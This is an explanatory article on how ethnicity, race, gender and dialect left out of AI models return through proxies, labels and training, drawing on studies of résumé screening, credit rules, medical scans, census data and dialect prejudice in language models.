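# How social and cultural variables left out of AI models still shape outputs, evaluations and human judgement

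## What does it mean for a variable left out of a model to come back?

An employer in Singapore deletes the names from a batch of résumés and has an AI model score them. One résumé lists the applicant's languages as English and Tamil. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used this marker in a résumé-screening experiment because Singapore's census designates Tamil as the mother tongue of residents it classes as Indian. A person or a model can use the languages line to make a good guess at the ethnicity the employer meant to hide.

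In this example, ethnicity is an excluded variable, meaning a social or cultural characteristic that designers removed from a model's inputs or never recorded. Other common ones are race, gender, dialect, religion and culture. An excluded variable comes back when results still differ between the groups it defines. Researchers often call such a difference bias, which in its purely descriptive sense means a systematic shift in outputs. Whether a given shift is unfair or unlawful is a separate question.

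### Inputs, labels and proxies

A predictive model is a program that turns inputs into an output, such as a score, and its designers fit it to past examples. An input is any information the model receives, such as a line of a résumé, a postcode or a blood test. A label is the answer attached to a past example, such as whether a firm hired an applicant or a borrower repaid a loan, and the model learns to reproduce it. Labels need as much scrutiny as inputs. A column headed "hired" records earlier managers' decisions, and if those managers turned Tamil speakers away, a model that reproduces the column well will tend to do the same.

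A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in decisions is restricted by law. Many excluded variables are protected attributes, but a person's dialect can be missing from a model's inputs even where no law mentions it. A proxy is an input that is correlated with an excluded variable and can stand in for it, as the Tamil line does for ethnicity.

Fairness through unawareness means withholding protected attributes from a model and changing nothing else. *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)*, an entry in a catalogue of techniques from the UK's Alan Turing Institute, describes it as the most basic fairness intervention. The model can't use the attribute directly, but it can still use any school, postcode or previous job that correlates with it. The entry lists as a limitation that finding all such proxies is practically impossible when a dataset has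 many columns.

### Why designers leave social variables out

The law is often the firmest reason for leaving a variable out. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). It also bars them from asking about these characteristics, with listed exceptions such as information regulators need to check compliance. A bank that obeys both provisions never has the variable in its files, so it does not need to delete it.

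Regulation B also used to contain an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disadvantaged one group more than others, even if nobody intended the result. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), removed the test in April 2026 and declared that the Act does not recognise this kind of liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. Withholding the attribute now does more to make a lender compliant with the Act than it did before, but postcodes still correlate with race.

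Privacy is another motive, since a name identifies a person as well as hinting at a group. A third is a wish for neutrality, which is strong in medicine. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* (2024) criticizes the use of race and ethnicity in a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. It argues that both are social categories with no biological basis, and that including them in the calculation harms Black and Hispanic women. However, the Alan Turing Institute notes that leaving out an attribute may make a model less accurate if the attribute carries legitimate predictive information.

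Variables are often left out without anyone deciding to exclude them. Application forms rarely have a box for dialect, and the people who assemble a dataset work with the columns they inherit. A designer who removed a column can still use it after the model has run to compare outcomes between groups. If nobody recorded the variable, the designer needs new data or has to estimate each person's group from proxies to make that comparison.

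### Recoverability and reliance

Recoverability is how accurately an observer can predict an excluded variable from the remaining inputs. Researchers measure it by having a model or a panel of people guess each person's group, then checking the guesses against the truth. Reliance is how much a model's output changes when a given input changes and everything else stays fixed. Researchers usually measure it with a counterfactual pair, such as two résumés that are identical except that one lists Tamil and the other lists Mandarin. The language is a cue, meaning a detail that suggests a person's group without stating it.

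US courts use a test of the same form to decide causation in discrimination cases. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes a 2020 Supreme Court decision on employment, in which the justices say that under the "but-for" test, courts must "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

Recoverability and reliance are different properties of a system, and treating evidence of one as evidence of the other causes much confusion. Suppose that two models score the Tamil and Mandarin résumés, and both correctly identify the applicants' ethnicity when asked. The first model gives both résumés 78 points, while the second gives the Mandarin version 78 and the Tamil version 74. Ethnicity is equally recoverable in both models, but only the second relies on the cue. In real systems, Tan and colleagues found high recoverability in every model they tested for it, but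 the gap in hiring outcomes between groups varied by model.

Low recoverability does not rule out group differences either. Suppose a group makes up half of a city's population and 55 per cent of one district's. Guessing a person's group from that district's postcode is only slightly better than chance. Yet a model that takes 20 points off everyone who lives there relies heavily on the postcode, and the group loses slightly more on average than the rest of the city. Designers can rule out group differences without testing the model only if the remaining inputs, taken together, carry no information about the group. The outputs then carry none either, because the model computes them from those inputs.

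The result of a counterfactual pair also needs interpretation. Swapping one language for another changes a signal of ethnicity but not ethnicity itself. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, argues that such experiments can still detect discrimination, and that this is compatible with race being a social construct. But a signal may mean more than one thing. A model might mark the Tamil résumé down because Tamil tracks ethnicity, or mark the Mandarin résumé up because the firm has Mandarin-speaking customers, and either could produce the same four-point gap.

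### Ghost variables

Scholars in science studies, the field that examines how researchers produce knowledge, use the term "ghost variable" for a variable that is officially absent but still has an effect. *Sensing Race as a Ghost Variable in Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Karkazis and Jordan-Young, 2020) introduces a special journal issue on the subject. It borrows the term from programming, where a ghost variable is one that corresponds to no physical entity, and applies it to race in areas of science where race is "submerged and disavowed, yet wields power". The cases in the issue include hair patterns, food tastes, clinic locations and job classifications. The metaphor adds history to the idea of a proxy, which is a correlation in the data at hand. Karkazis and Jordan-Young ask how hair or a job title came to have a racial meaning, and what remains of that meaning after someone tries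 to erase it.

Polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition that affects about one woman in eight, is one example. It was recently renamed polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome (Endocrine News, *Polyendocrine Metabolic Ovarian Syndrome*). The diagnostic criteria combine body hair with testosterone, and neither measurement includes race. In *Hair, Hormones, and Haunting*, Carlin and Kramer (2020) traced the links that researchers draw between race and body hair, body hair and testosterone, and testosterone and race. They found all three ambiguous and inconsistent. Together, however, the links appear to support one another, which makes the doubts about each one easier to overlook. Race can then shape how doctors understand the disease even though no single step in the reasoning establishes that it should.

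Clinicians assess excess hair with the Ferriman-Gallwey score, which was originally based on a sample of 60 Caucasian women, according to *Race, rather than skin pigmentation, predicts facial hair growth in women* (Javorsky, Perkins and colleagues, 2014). A clinic can apply the score to every patient without recording anyone's race and still judge them all by a standard that began with those 60 women.

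For this reason, some clinicians want diagnosis to account for race or ethnicity explicitly. *Ethnicity matters* (Sengupta and Dutta, 2026) calls for population-specific cut-offs in every part of the diagnosis, citing differences between ethnic groups in hair growth, hormone levels and insulin sensitivity. A 2026 review, *Where are we in the diagnosis and treatment of hirsutism?*, reports that excess hair is less common in East Asian populations, even among women who have the syndrome. If such differences are real and do not reflect the disease itself, a single threshold will miss patients in some populations and flag healthy women in others. If the evidence is as weak as Carlin and Kramer found, separate thresholds build a doubtful racial claim into the diagnosis. Leaving race off the form does not resolve this disagreement, which is about the quality of the measurements behind each link.

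An excluded variable can also enter through the choice of whom to measure. *The Powers of Testosterone* (Karkazis and Jordan-Young, 2018) examines a rule in international athletics that set a maximum for women's natural testosterone levels. The rule used a biological measurement that should apply to women of any race, yet sports authorities' own talks, publications and interviews indicated that the women under investigation came exclusively from the Global South. A threshold affects only the people someone decides to test, and scholars trace those decisions partly to an old association between femininity and whiteness.

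In other fields, the omitted variable returns through the vocabulary. *Chasing Ghosts* (De Wolfe, Arefin and colleagues, 2021) examines research on the human microbiome, the community of microbes that live in and on the body. Researchers in that field compare "Western" or "industrialized" microbiomes with those of Indigenous peoples, which they describe as closer to a natural state. De Wolfe and colleagues argue that these labels function as racial categories without naming race. Other studies link microbes in city buildings to asthma but rarely mention race, although segregation helped determine who lives in which buildings. The article also reports a keyword search of papers from 2000 to 2020, in which 14,103 papers on the human microbiome mentioned race or ethnicity and 114 of those also mentioned racism. This count is evidence of what researchers discuss, but it doesn't measure how many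 of the 14,103 papers would have reached a different result had they handled race differently.

That limit applies to most work on ghost variables, which is interpretive and historical. This work is good at explaining how an assumption got into a measurement but poor at showing how much any particular result depends on that assumption. That dependence is easier to measure in a computer model, because an experimenter can change one input and run the model again.

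### How a language model is trained

Removing a variable is a simple idea when the variable is a column in a table. But a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, receives ordinary text, which has no columns to remove.

Developers train such a model in stages, beginning with an enormous collection of text and a program containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a passage, the program assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is whatever comes next in it. Nobody records the religion or dialect of the people who wrote it either, but a model predicts the next word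 better if it has picked up from earlier lines what sort of person is writing, so training favours sensitivity to these unrecorded characteristics.

A model at this stage continues text and is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers usually train it further on examples of good answers and then on preference ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the standard method, if answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

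1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the first is 50 per cent. It rises to about 73 per cent if the first answer leads by one point, and about 88 per cent if it leads by two. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. Some developers train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, and others use another AI system to rate the answers. For mathematics and programming, automatic checks of the answer can replace ratings. When developers do use ratings, the model drifts towards whatever the raters liked, and the procedure does not distinguish a preference for accurate answers from a preference for a familiar style of English.

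### Where the variable returns

An excluded variable can return in a model's outputs, in the tests and ratings people use to judge the model, and in the decisions of people who use its advice. The Tamil résumé's lower score is an example of the variable returning in outputs, and most research on the subject deals with similar cases.

Evaluation can hide the influence of an omitted variable or introduce it. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. If many of the questions assume knowledge of life in the United States, a high score is weak evidence of how well the model serves someone in Jakarta. A developer who picks the model with the highest score has then let culture influence the choice without recording it. Developers use ratings both to judge a finished model and to train the next one, so a taste that the raters share can change the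 model and also make the change look like an improvement.

Finally, people can see the same cues as the software. In the Singapore experiment, volunteers who saw all the markers on a nameless résumé identified the intended ethnicity without error. A recruiter who receives a ranked list can also read the languages line on a résumé, and may accept the model's ranking for some applicants and overrule it for others. Hiring could then differ by ethnicity even if the model did not rely on the cue at all, and an audit that examined only the model's scores would miss the difference.

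## How does a predictive model recover a variable it was never given?

If earlier decisions treated two groups differently, any input that helps tell the groups apart also helps a model reproduce those decisions, so the fitted model will usually give that input some weight. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A short derivation shows how much of the difference in treatment such a model reproduces.

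### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose that loan officers used to score applicants according to the rule

*y* = *bX* + *cz* + *e*.

Here *y* is the score, *X* stands for the ordinary inputs, such as income, and *b* for their weights. The variable *z* is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. The number *c* is the direct group gap, meaning the points that group membership adds or subtracts when all other inputs are the same. The last term, *e*, is random noise.

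A designer now deletes *z* and fits a linear model to *X* alone, choosing the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. To see what happens, split *z* into two parts. Let *ẑ* be the best linear prediction of *z* from *X*, and let *u* be the remainder, which has no correlation with *X*. Substituting *z* = *ẑ* + *u* gives

*y* = *bX* + *cẑ* + (*cu* + *e*).

The part in brackets is uncorrelated with *X*, so a linear model can't predict any of it. But *ẑ* is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the model can reproduce it in full. With enough data, the fitted model is *bX* + *cẑ*. The weights on the remaining inputs now include part of the deleted variable's effect, which econometricians call omitted-variable bias. *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017) derives this bias for a salary model in which the weight on education includes some of the effect of ethnicity, and recommends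 fitting the model with ethnicity included and then removing the ethnicity component.

The part of the direct gap that returns is *c* times the difference between the two groups' average *ẑ*. That difference equals the covariance of *ẑ* and *z* divided by the variance of *z*. Because *u* is uncorrelated with *ẑ*, the covariance is simply the variance of *ẑ*. The ratio of the two variances is *R*², the share of the variation in *z* that the remaining inputs explain, so the gap that returns is

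*c* × *R*².

The model recovers none of the direct gap if the inputs contain no linear information about the group (*R*² = 0), and all of it if they identify the group perfectly (*R*² = 1), in which case deleting the variable has no effect. Any difference between the groups in the ordinary inputs, the *bX* part, is added to the recovered gap.

Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods of equal size. Group 1 makes up 80 per cent of neighbourhood A and 20 per cent of neighbourhood B, and past decisions took 10 points off every member of group 1. The new model receives only the neighbourhood. The best prediction of *z* (1 for members of group 1, 0 for everyone else) from neighbourhood is 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, so the model takes 8 points off everyone in A and 2 off everyone in B.

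| Residents | Share of the city | Past penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 in A | 40% | 10 | 8 |
| Group 1 in B | 10% | 10 | 2 |
| Group 0 in A | 10% | 0 | 8 |
| Group 0 in B | 40% | 0 | 2 |

The model now deducts 6 points more for living in A than for living in B. Members of group 1 lose 6.8 points on average and members of group 0 lose 3.2. The gap of 3.6 is 36% of the original 10 points, and this share is the square of the 0.6 correlation between neighbourhood and group. Group 0 residents of A, who had no penalty before, now lose 8 points because of who their neighbours are.

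According to *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022), Amazon's free same-day delivery service excluded predominantly Black neighbourhoods even though race was left out, because inputs such as zip code could act as proxies for it. Bloomberg covered the case in 2016.

An auditor can look for this effect by fitting the model with and without the group variable and comparing the weights. In the two-neighbourhood city, the weight on neighbourhood is zero with the group variable and 6 points without it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces this view of proxies back at least to a US Federal Trade Commission report, but describes how the comparison can mislead. Ridge regression, a variant of least squares that favours small weights, may give two nearly identical inputs a weight of 0.5 each, but give either one a weight of 1 when the other is missing, so the doubling reflects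 the fitting method as much as the input.

In *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables*, Delicado and Peña (2019) use the term "ghost variable" for *ẑ*, the expected value of a variable given all the others. Unlike the ghost variables of science studies, theirs is a number that a computer can calculate. To measure how much a complex model depends on each input, they propose replacing the input with its ghost variable and recording how far the predictions move. They show that in multiple linear regression this is equivalent to deleting the input.

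In the two-neighbourhood city, deleting race changes the predictions by a root-mean-square average of 4 points. With better proxies, the change would be smaller. A designer who deletes race and sees the predictions hardly change may therefore be wrong to conclude that race never mattered, because the same result appears when race mattered a great deal and the other inputs identify it well.

### How weak proxies combine

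A single proxy as strong as the neighbourhood in this example is easy to spot. Weak proxies are harder to spot, and a model can combine them. Suppose that 60 per cent of group 1 and 40 per cent of an equally large group 0 share some trait, such as shopping at a particular chain. Guessing a person's group from that trait is right 60 per cent of the time, and a linear model using only that trait reproduces 4 per cent of the direct gap. With 25 such traits, independent of one another within each group, guessing the group that most of the traits point to is right about 85 per cent of the time, and a linear model reproduces about half the gap. With 101 traits, the figures are about 98 per cent and four-fifths. Real traits overlap, so the gains are smaller, but a designer who checks the columns one at a time and finds none that predicts group more than 60 per cent of the time could still miss most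 of the problem.

In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the recorded race or ethnicity of intensive-care patients from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They compared 844 Black patients with 844 White patients matched on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. The groups' readings were very close, with typical heart rates of 87 and 84 beats a minute. Yet the best-tuned model reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.74, which means that it would give a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other about 74% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.

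Much of the signal came from pulse oximeters, which estimate oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin and give readings that are affected by skin colour. When the researchers left out blood pressure and used oximeter readings for oxygen, the AUC was 0.72. It fell to 0.60 when they used oxygen measured from an arterial line instead.

Flexible models can also find proxies that a linear model can't represent. For example, young people in district A and old people in district B might belong to group 1, and everyone else to group 0. If the four sets of people are equally large, neither age nor district alone helps predict the group, but the two together identify it perfectly. A decision tree, which splits people by one question after another, can represent this pattern with two questions. For flexible models, *ẑ* in the derivation is the best prediction from any function of the inputs,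 rather than the best weighted sum of them.

Deleting every column that correlates with the group therefore doesn't reliably prevent a model from recovering it. In *Potential Biased Outcomes on Child Welfare and Racial Minorities in New Zealand*, Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis (2023) point out that correlation measures only linear dependence, so this method can miss interactions between columns. They add that it also discards useful information. Some auditing algorithms search directly for combinations of columns that reveal the group.

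The vital-signs experiment gives mixed evidence on how much a model's flexibility matters in practice. On the full set of readings, logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 0.61, while the more flexible tuned tree-based model scored 0.74. On the set with oximeter readings and no blood pressure, logistic regression scored 0.73 and the tree-based model no longer had an advantage.

### Dropping gender from census data

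In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) tested unawareness, which means leaving the protected variable out of the model. They trained models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from the Adult data, about 48,000 records from a 1994 US census that researchers often use to compare fairness methods. They measured disparate impact, which they define as the rate of positive outcomes among women divided by the rate among men. The ratio was 0.36 in the data and lower still in the models' predictions.

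They then removed gender and retrained three kinds of model: logistic regression, a decision tree and gradient boosting, which combines many small trees. Disparate impact and accuracy remained "almost unchanged". Training on equal numbers of men and women, with gender left in, made little difference either.

Withholding gender did not narrow the gap. Besse and colleagues think it very likely that the models reconstructed gender from the other columns. The derivation is also consistent with a second explanation, that the models hardly used gender even when they had it. If women in the data worked fewer paid hours, for example, a model that used hours would predict lower incomes for them even if it had never given gender any weight.

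The same experiment showed a weakness in a common legal test for discrimination. In France, investigators may change one protected attribute in an application and compare the responses. Besse and colleagues applied this test to the models by switching the recorded gender, and it detected no discrimination when other columns carried the same information. They also built a model to pass the test by giving each person the better of the decisions for "male" and "female". It passed every time, but the disparate impact barely changed. The test measures only whether a model relies on the gender column, so it can miss a model that relies on other columns correlated with gender.

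### When the label carries the variable

In the derivation, *R*² depends on the inputs and *c* depends on the label. A label can create a gap between groups that are alike in the quantity the designer cares about.

The best-known example is a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm did not take race as an input. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained it to predict the cost of care. As Velichkovska and colleagues summarize the study, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, and the error halved the number of Black patients referred for complex care. The health system had been spending less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, which lowered Black patients' risk scores, so a more accurate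 prediction of cost would not have corrected the error.

The first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff in a Pennsylvania county assess reports of child maltreatment, predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the authorities would place the child outside the home. Barmomanesh and Miranda-Soberanis recount that predicting repeat reports gave high scores to children in custody disputes, where relatives call repeatedly about the same matter. It also over-represented Black children, because racial bias had affected who reported whom. The second version dropped repeat reports and predicted only serious safety concerns of the kind that usually lead to a court-ordered placement. This outcome is closer to harm itself, but it still records what officials decided.

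The choice of label affects evaluation too. Developers of risk models in New Zealand left ethnicity out of the inputs but used it to check the results. In one study, Māori children made up 69 per cent of those with the highest 5 per cent of scores and 61 per cent of those known to have been maltreated by the age of two. The comparison is imperfect because it compares a small high-risk group with all recorded cases. If the authorities investigate Māori families more often, the 61 per cent also overstates the Māori share of actual maltreatment.

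### Race in medical images

Models can predict a patient's race from medical scans, although until recently radiologists widely assumed that scans did not reveal it. Unlike a table, a scan has no column headings for a designer to read. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from datasets the models had not seen in training. It was 0.81 for mammograms.

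The researchers tried to find out how the models did it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave at most 0.65. Accuracy stayed high even after they filtered the images so heavily that the radiologists on the team could no longer tell they were X-rays. Cropping did little to prevent recognition either, since one-ninth of an image was usually enough. Blanking out a suspicious region, as one might delete a postcode from a dataset, would therefore not work.

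The source of the racial signal in chest X-rays is still in dispute. *RadDiff* (2026) argues that race prediction depends largely on non-biological factors, including how staff acquire the images. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that models predicted race much less well than age or sex, that the predictions carried over poorly between institutions, and that they seemed to work through known confounders. But Gichoya and colleagues had earlier reported evidence that differences between hospitals or machines do not fully explain the signal, because their models still predicted race when trained on images from a single hospital or machine.

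A more important dispute is whether models that diagnose disease use information about race. Gichoya and colleagues stated that they had found no new differences in performance between races, but they also wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability". *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) showed why the usual test can't determine whether a model uses race. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer weighs them to produce a diagnosis. To test for race, researchers freeze the features and train a new final layer to predict it. If this works, race can be recovered from the features, but the original layer may give no weight to the combination of features that reveals it.

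A model's features can encode race even when race could not have helped the model in training. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, race predictors built on top of models that estimate breast density had AUCs of about 0.79 to 0.83, whether or not the density models had seen patients of different races during training.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that diagnostic models take demographic shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on one collection of chest X-rays, varying the task and the training method, and found that models whose features contained more information about a patient's demographic group tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. For race, the correlation was 0.71 when the task was detecting fluid around the lungs.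 This is better evidence that models use demographic information than showing only that the information can be recovered from their features. But it is still a correlation across models, and a training method that produces richer features of every kind might increase both the demographic information and the error gaps.

More recent results suggest a smaller role for race. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a diagnostic model using several practices known to reduce bias, such as restricting the data to frontal views. A new final layer could then predict race with an AUC of only 0.64. They note that in earlier work, single-disease models encoded race about as much as a network trained on everyday photographs, which suggests little or no shortcut learning. Large general-purpose models may be different. *Risk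 of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* found that racial groups differed more in the features of one such model than in those of a model trained on a single dataset.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far, comparing 117 chest X-ray models within each of two US hospitals. No model in either hospital differed significantly between races in how well it ranked patients with a condition above patients without it. But at the cutoff score for flagging an image, the most affected racial group typically had 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition than the least affected group in one hospital, and 6 more in the other. The difference was statistically significant for 107 models in the first hospital and 54 in the second.

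A term like *cẑ* would produce this pattern, because adding the same amount to every score in a group keeps the ranking within the group and puts more people above the threshold. But so would a real difference between the patients, such as a higher rate of some other lung disease. The gap usually remained when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age imaged from the same angle. It also appeared when the part of the model that extracts features had random, untrained weights, so what that part learned about race can't be the only cause. Lotfinia and colleagues say their test does not identify the cause.

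### The multiplicity defence of unawareness

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the usual view that withholding an attribute reduces explicit bias but is generally insufficient because of proxies. Critics add that withholding it can make predictions worse for everyone. In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) accept the criticism about proxies but dispute the one about worse predictions.

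Many models can fit the same data about equally well and still make different decisions about individuals, which is called model multiplicity. Höltgen and Oliver argue that withholding an attribute is a simple way to choose one of these models, and often one with a smaller gap between groups. The reason is clearest in logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve. Group membership shifts the total by a fixed amount. A shift that raises a probability from 90 to 95 per cent would raise it from 50 to 68 per cent in the middle of the curve, where it is steepest. If the decision threshold is 50 per cent, a modest average difference between groups can change the decision for many people near that threshold. Each of these people has a roughly even chance of either outcome, so deciding their cases differently reduces accuracy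 only slightly.

Höltgen and Oliver illustrate this with two models that use New York census data to predict whether people earn at least $50,000, one from education alone and the other from education and sex. The model that included sex selected 47.7 per cent of men and 21.2 per cent of women, and in effect required women to have a master's degree where an associate's degree was enough for men. Leaving sex out changed those rates to 38.9 per cent of men and 44.9 per cent of women, and lowered accuracy from 70.0 to 69.9 per cent.

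The same tendency appeared in larger models fitted to two US census datasets and to Swiss records of unemployed people. Withholding an attribute never reduced accuracy by as much as 1 per cent, and sometimes increased it, while the difference in selection rates between groups usually shrank by 15 to 80 per cent. For race, the reduction was about 20 per cent. In a simulation based on an Austrian plan to deny job training to people with the poorest prospects, a tree-based model given gender placed 8.3 per cent of women and 3.9 per cent of men in the excluded category. Without gender, the figures were 6.1 and 4.5 per cent.

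These results fit the derivation. Deleting *z* reduces the direct gap from *c* to *c* × *R*², which is a real improvement when *c* is large and the proxies are imperfect. The benefit also depends on how many people are near the threshold, which may help to explain why Besse and colleagues saw almost no change on a similar task. Fifty thousand dollars was a much higher income in 1994, and only about 24 per cent of the people in their data earned more, so fewer may have been near the threshold. They also measured a ratio of selection rates, whereas Höltgen and Oliver measured a difference.

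The defence therefore shows that unawareness need not reduce accuracy, but it does not refute the objection about proxies. It also doesn't help when the label is wrong, because models with and without the attribute then learn from the same faulty record. Nor does it show that leaving an attribute out is always fairer. If a symptom predicts disease in one group but not in another, a model needs information about group membership to predict well for both. Höltgen and Oliver warn against excluding attributes by default and suggest building both versions where possible, but a lender that may not ask its customers about race can build only the version without it.

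## What do language models infer from the way a person writes, and does it change their answers?

Like that lender, a chatbot's developers usually know little about the race of the people who use their product. But those people write to the chatbot, sometimes for hours, and their writing contains clues to who they are.

### Why next-word prediction rewards attention to the writer

Suppose that two equally large groups of people write online. At a certain point in a sentence, members of group 1 use a particular word 20 per cent of the time and members of group 0 use it 1 per cent of the time. A model with no information about the writer does best to give the word a probability of 10.5 per cent. If the earlier lines make it 90 per cent likely that the writer belongs to group 1, the best probability rises to 18.1 per cent (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1). In general, the best prediction is a sum over the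 possible groups:

*P*(word | text) = Σ *P*(group | text) × *P*(word | group, text).

Whenever groups use words differently, a model predicts text better if it uses the evidence about the writer. It doesn't need a label for the group, because it can reach the same probabilities by learning that certain spellings make certain later words more likely. We can therefore expect models to be sensitive to a writer's habits, but not necessarily to have an internal category such as "young woman".

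Ordinary text contains evidence of the writer's gender, age and country. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on Reddit comments to predict what the commenters had disclosed about themselves elsewhere on the site. For gender, the classifiers' average F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was 0.25 higher than the score for always guessing the most common answer. Being from the US and being under 25 were almost as predictable. The improvement is smaller than it looks because the baseline is low. On evenly balanced groups, always giving the same answer scores only 0.33, while tossing a coin scores about 0.5. The researchers also concentrated on communities where early tests looked promising, and some commenters stated their gender in their comments.

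Real models also don't always predict that a writer will continue in the same dialect, as an ideal predictor would. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on passages in standard American English and in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All six gave a standard continuation the higher probability, whichever dialect the passage was in. When the models had to choose a continuation for a passage in African American English, Phi-4 chose the standard one 59.9 per cent of the time, while Gemma 3 chose the matching dialect 63.4 per cent of the time. A preference for standard English doesn't mean that a model failed to detect the dialect, since the passage could have raised the probability of a matching continuation without making it the more likely one.

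### Probing for a picture of the user

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Researchers look for traits such as the writer's age in these numbers by training a probe, a simple classifier like the new final layer in the tests for race in chest X-ray models. As in those tests, the probe measures whether a trait can be recovered from the activations, not whether the model relies on it.

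*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) describes two early results. In 2022, Lauscher and colleagues found that probes could predict an author's gender and age from a model's activations on social media posts and online reviews. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported high accuracy for age, gender and ethnicity in the chatbot Llama2Chat-13B, and argued that the chatbot maintains an internal "user model". However, they used dialogues that a language model had written to encode a user's identity, which may have contained clearer clues than people normally give.

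A writer's social group is harder to infer from real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B as the models processed conversations between people and chatbots. When the probes chose between two equally common groups, the best F1 scores were around 70 out of 100, compared with 50 for guessing. With all the groups included, the best scores were around 40.

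The researchers also gave 7,481 real conversations to Kimi K2.6, a much more capable model, and asked it to name seven traits of each user. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two traits, gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). On ethnicity it did worse (68.4 against 73.2). Neplenbroek and colleagues had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs, so Kimi may be capable of better guesses. Even so, a model seems able to infer only a little about a user from a single ordinary conversation.

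### The matched-guise experiments

Dialect is a much stronger cue. Since at least 1960, sociolinguists have studied attitudes to it with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the technique to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024).

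The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers inserted each version into a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. Each tweet and its translation form a counterfactual pair that varies the dialect, and the prompts never mention race. A second test used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because people who speak different dialects also tend to talk about different things. The results were similar.

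Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, of which GPT-4 was the newest. The adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When they asked it about African Americans by name, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The researchers call the first kind of association covert and the second overt. They compared both with surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. The overt associations were closest to the 2012 stereotypes, while the covert ones were closest to those from 1933 and more negative than those recorded in any of the surveys.

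The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models associated African American English most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of speakers of standard English, according to the study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of the second. Dialect alone changed the decisions, and in the same direction in almost every model, but these figures do not estimate the error rate of any real system because no court would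 decide a case on a tweet.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested the models on Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text. They found that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the stereotypes the models associated with African American English. Tweets with more features of African American English also produced stronger stereotypes.

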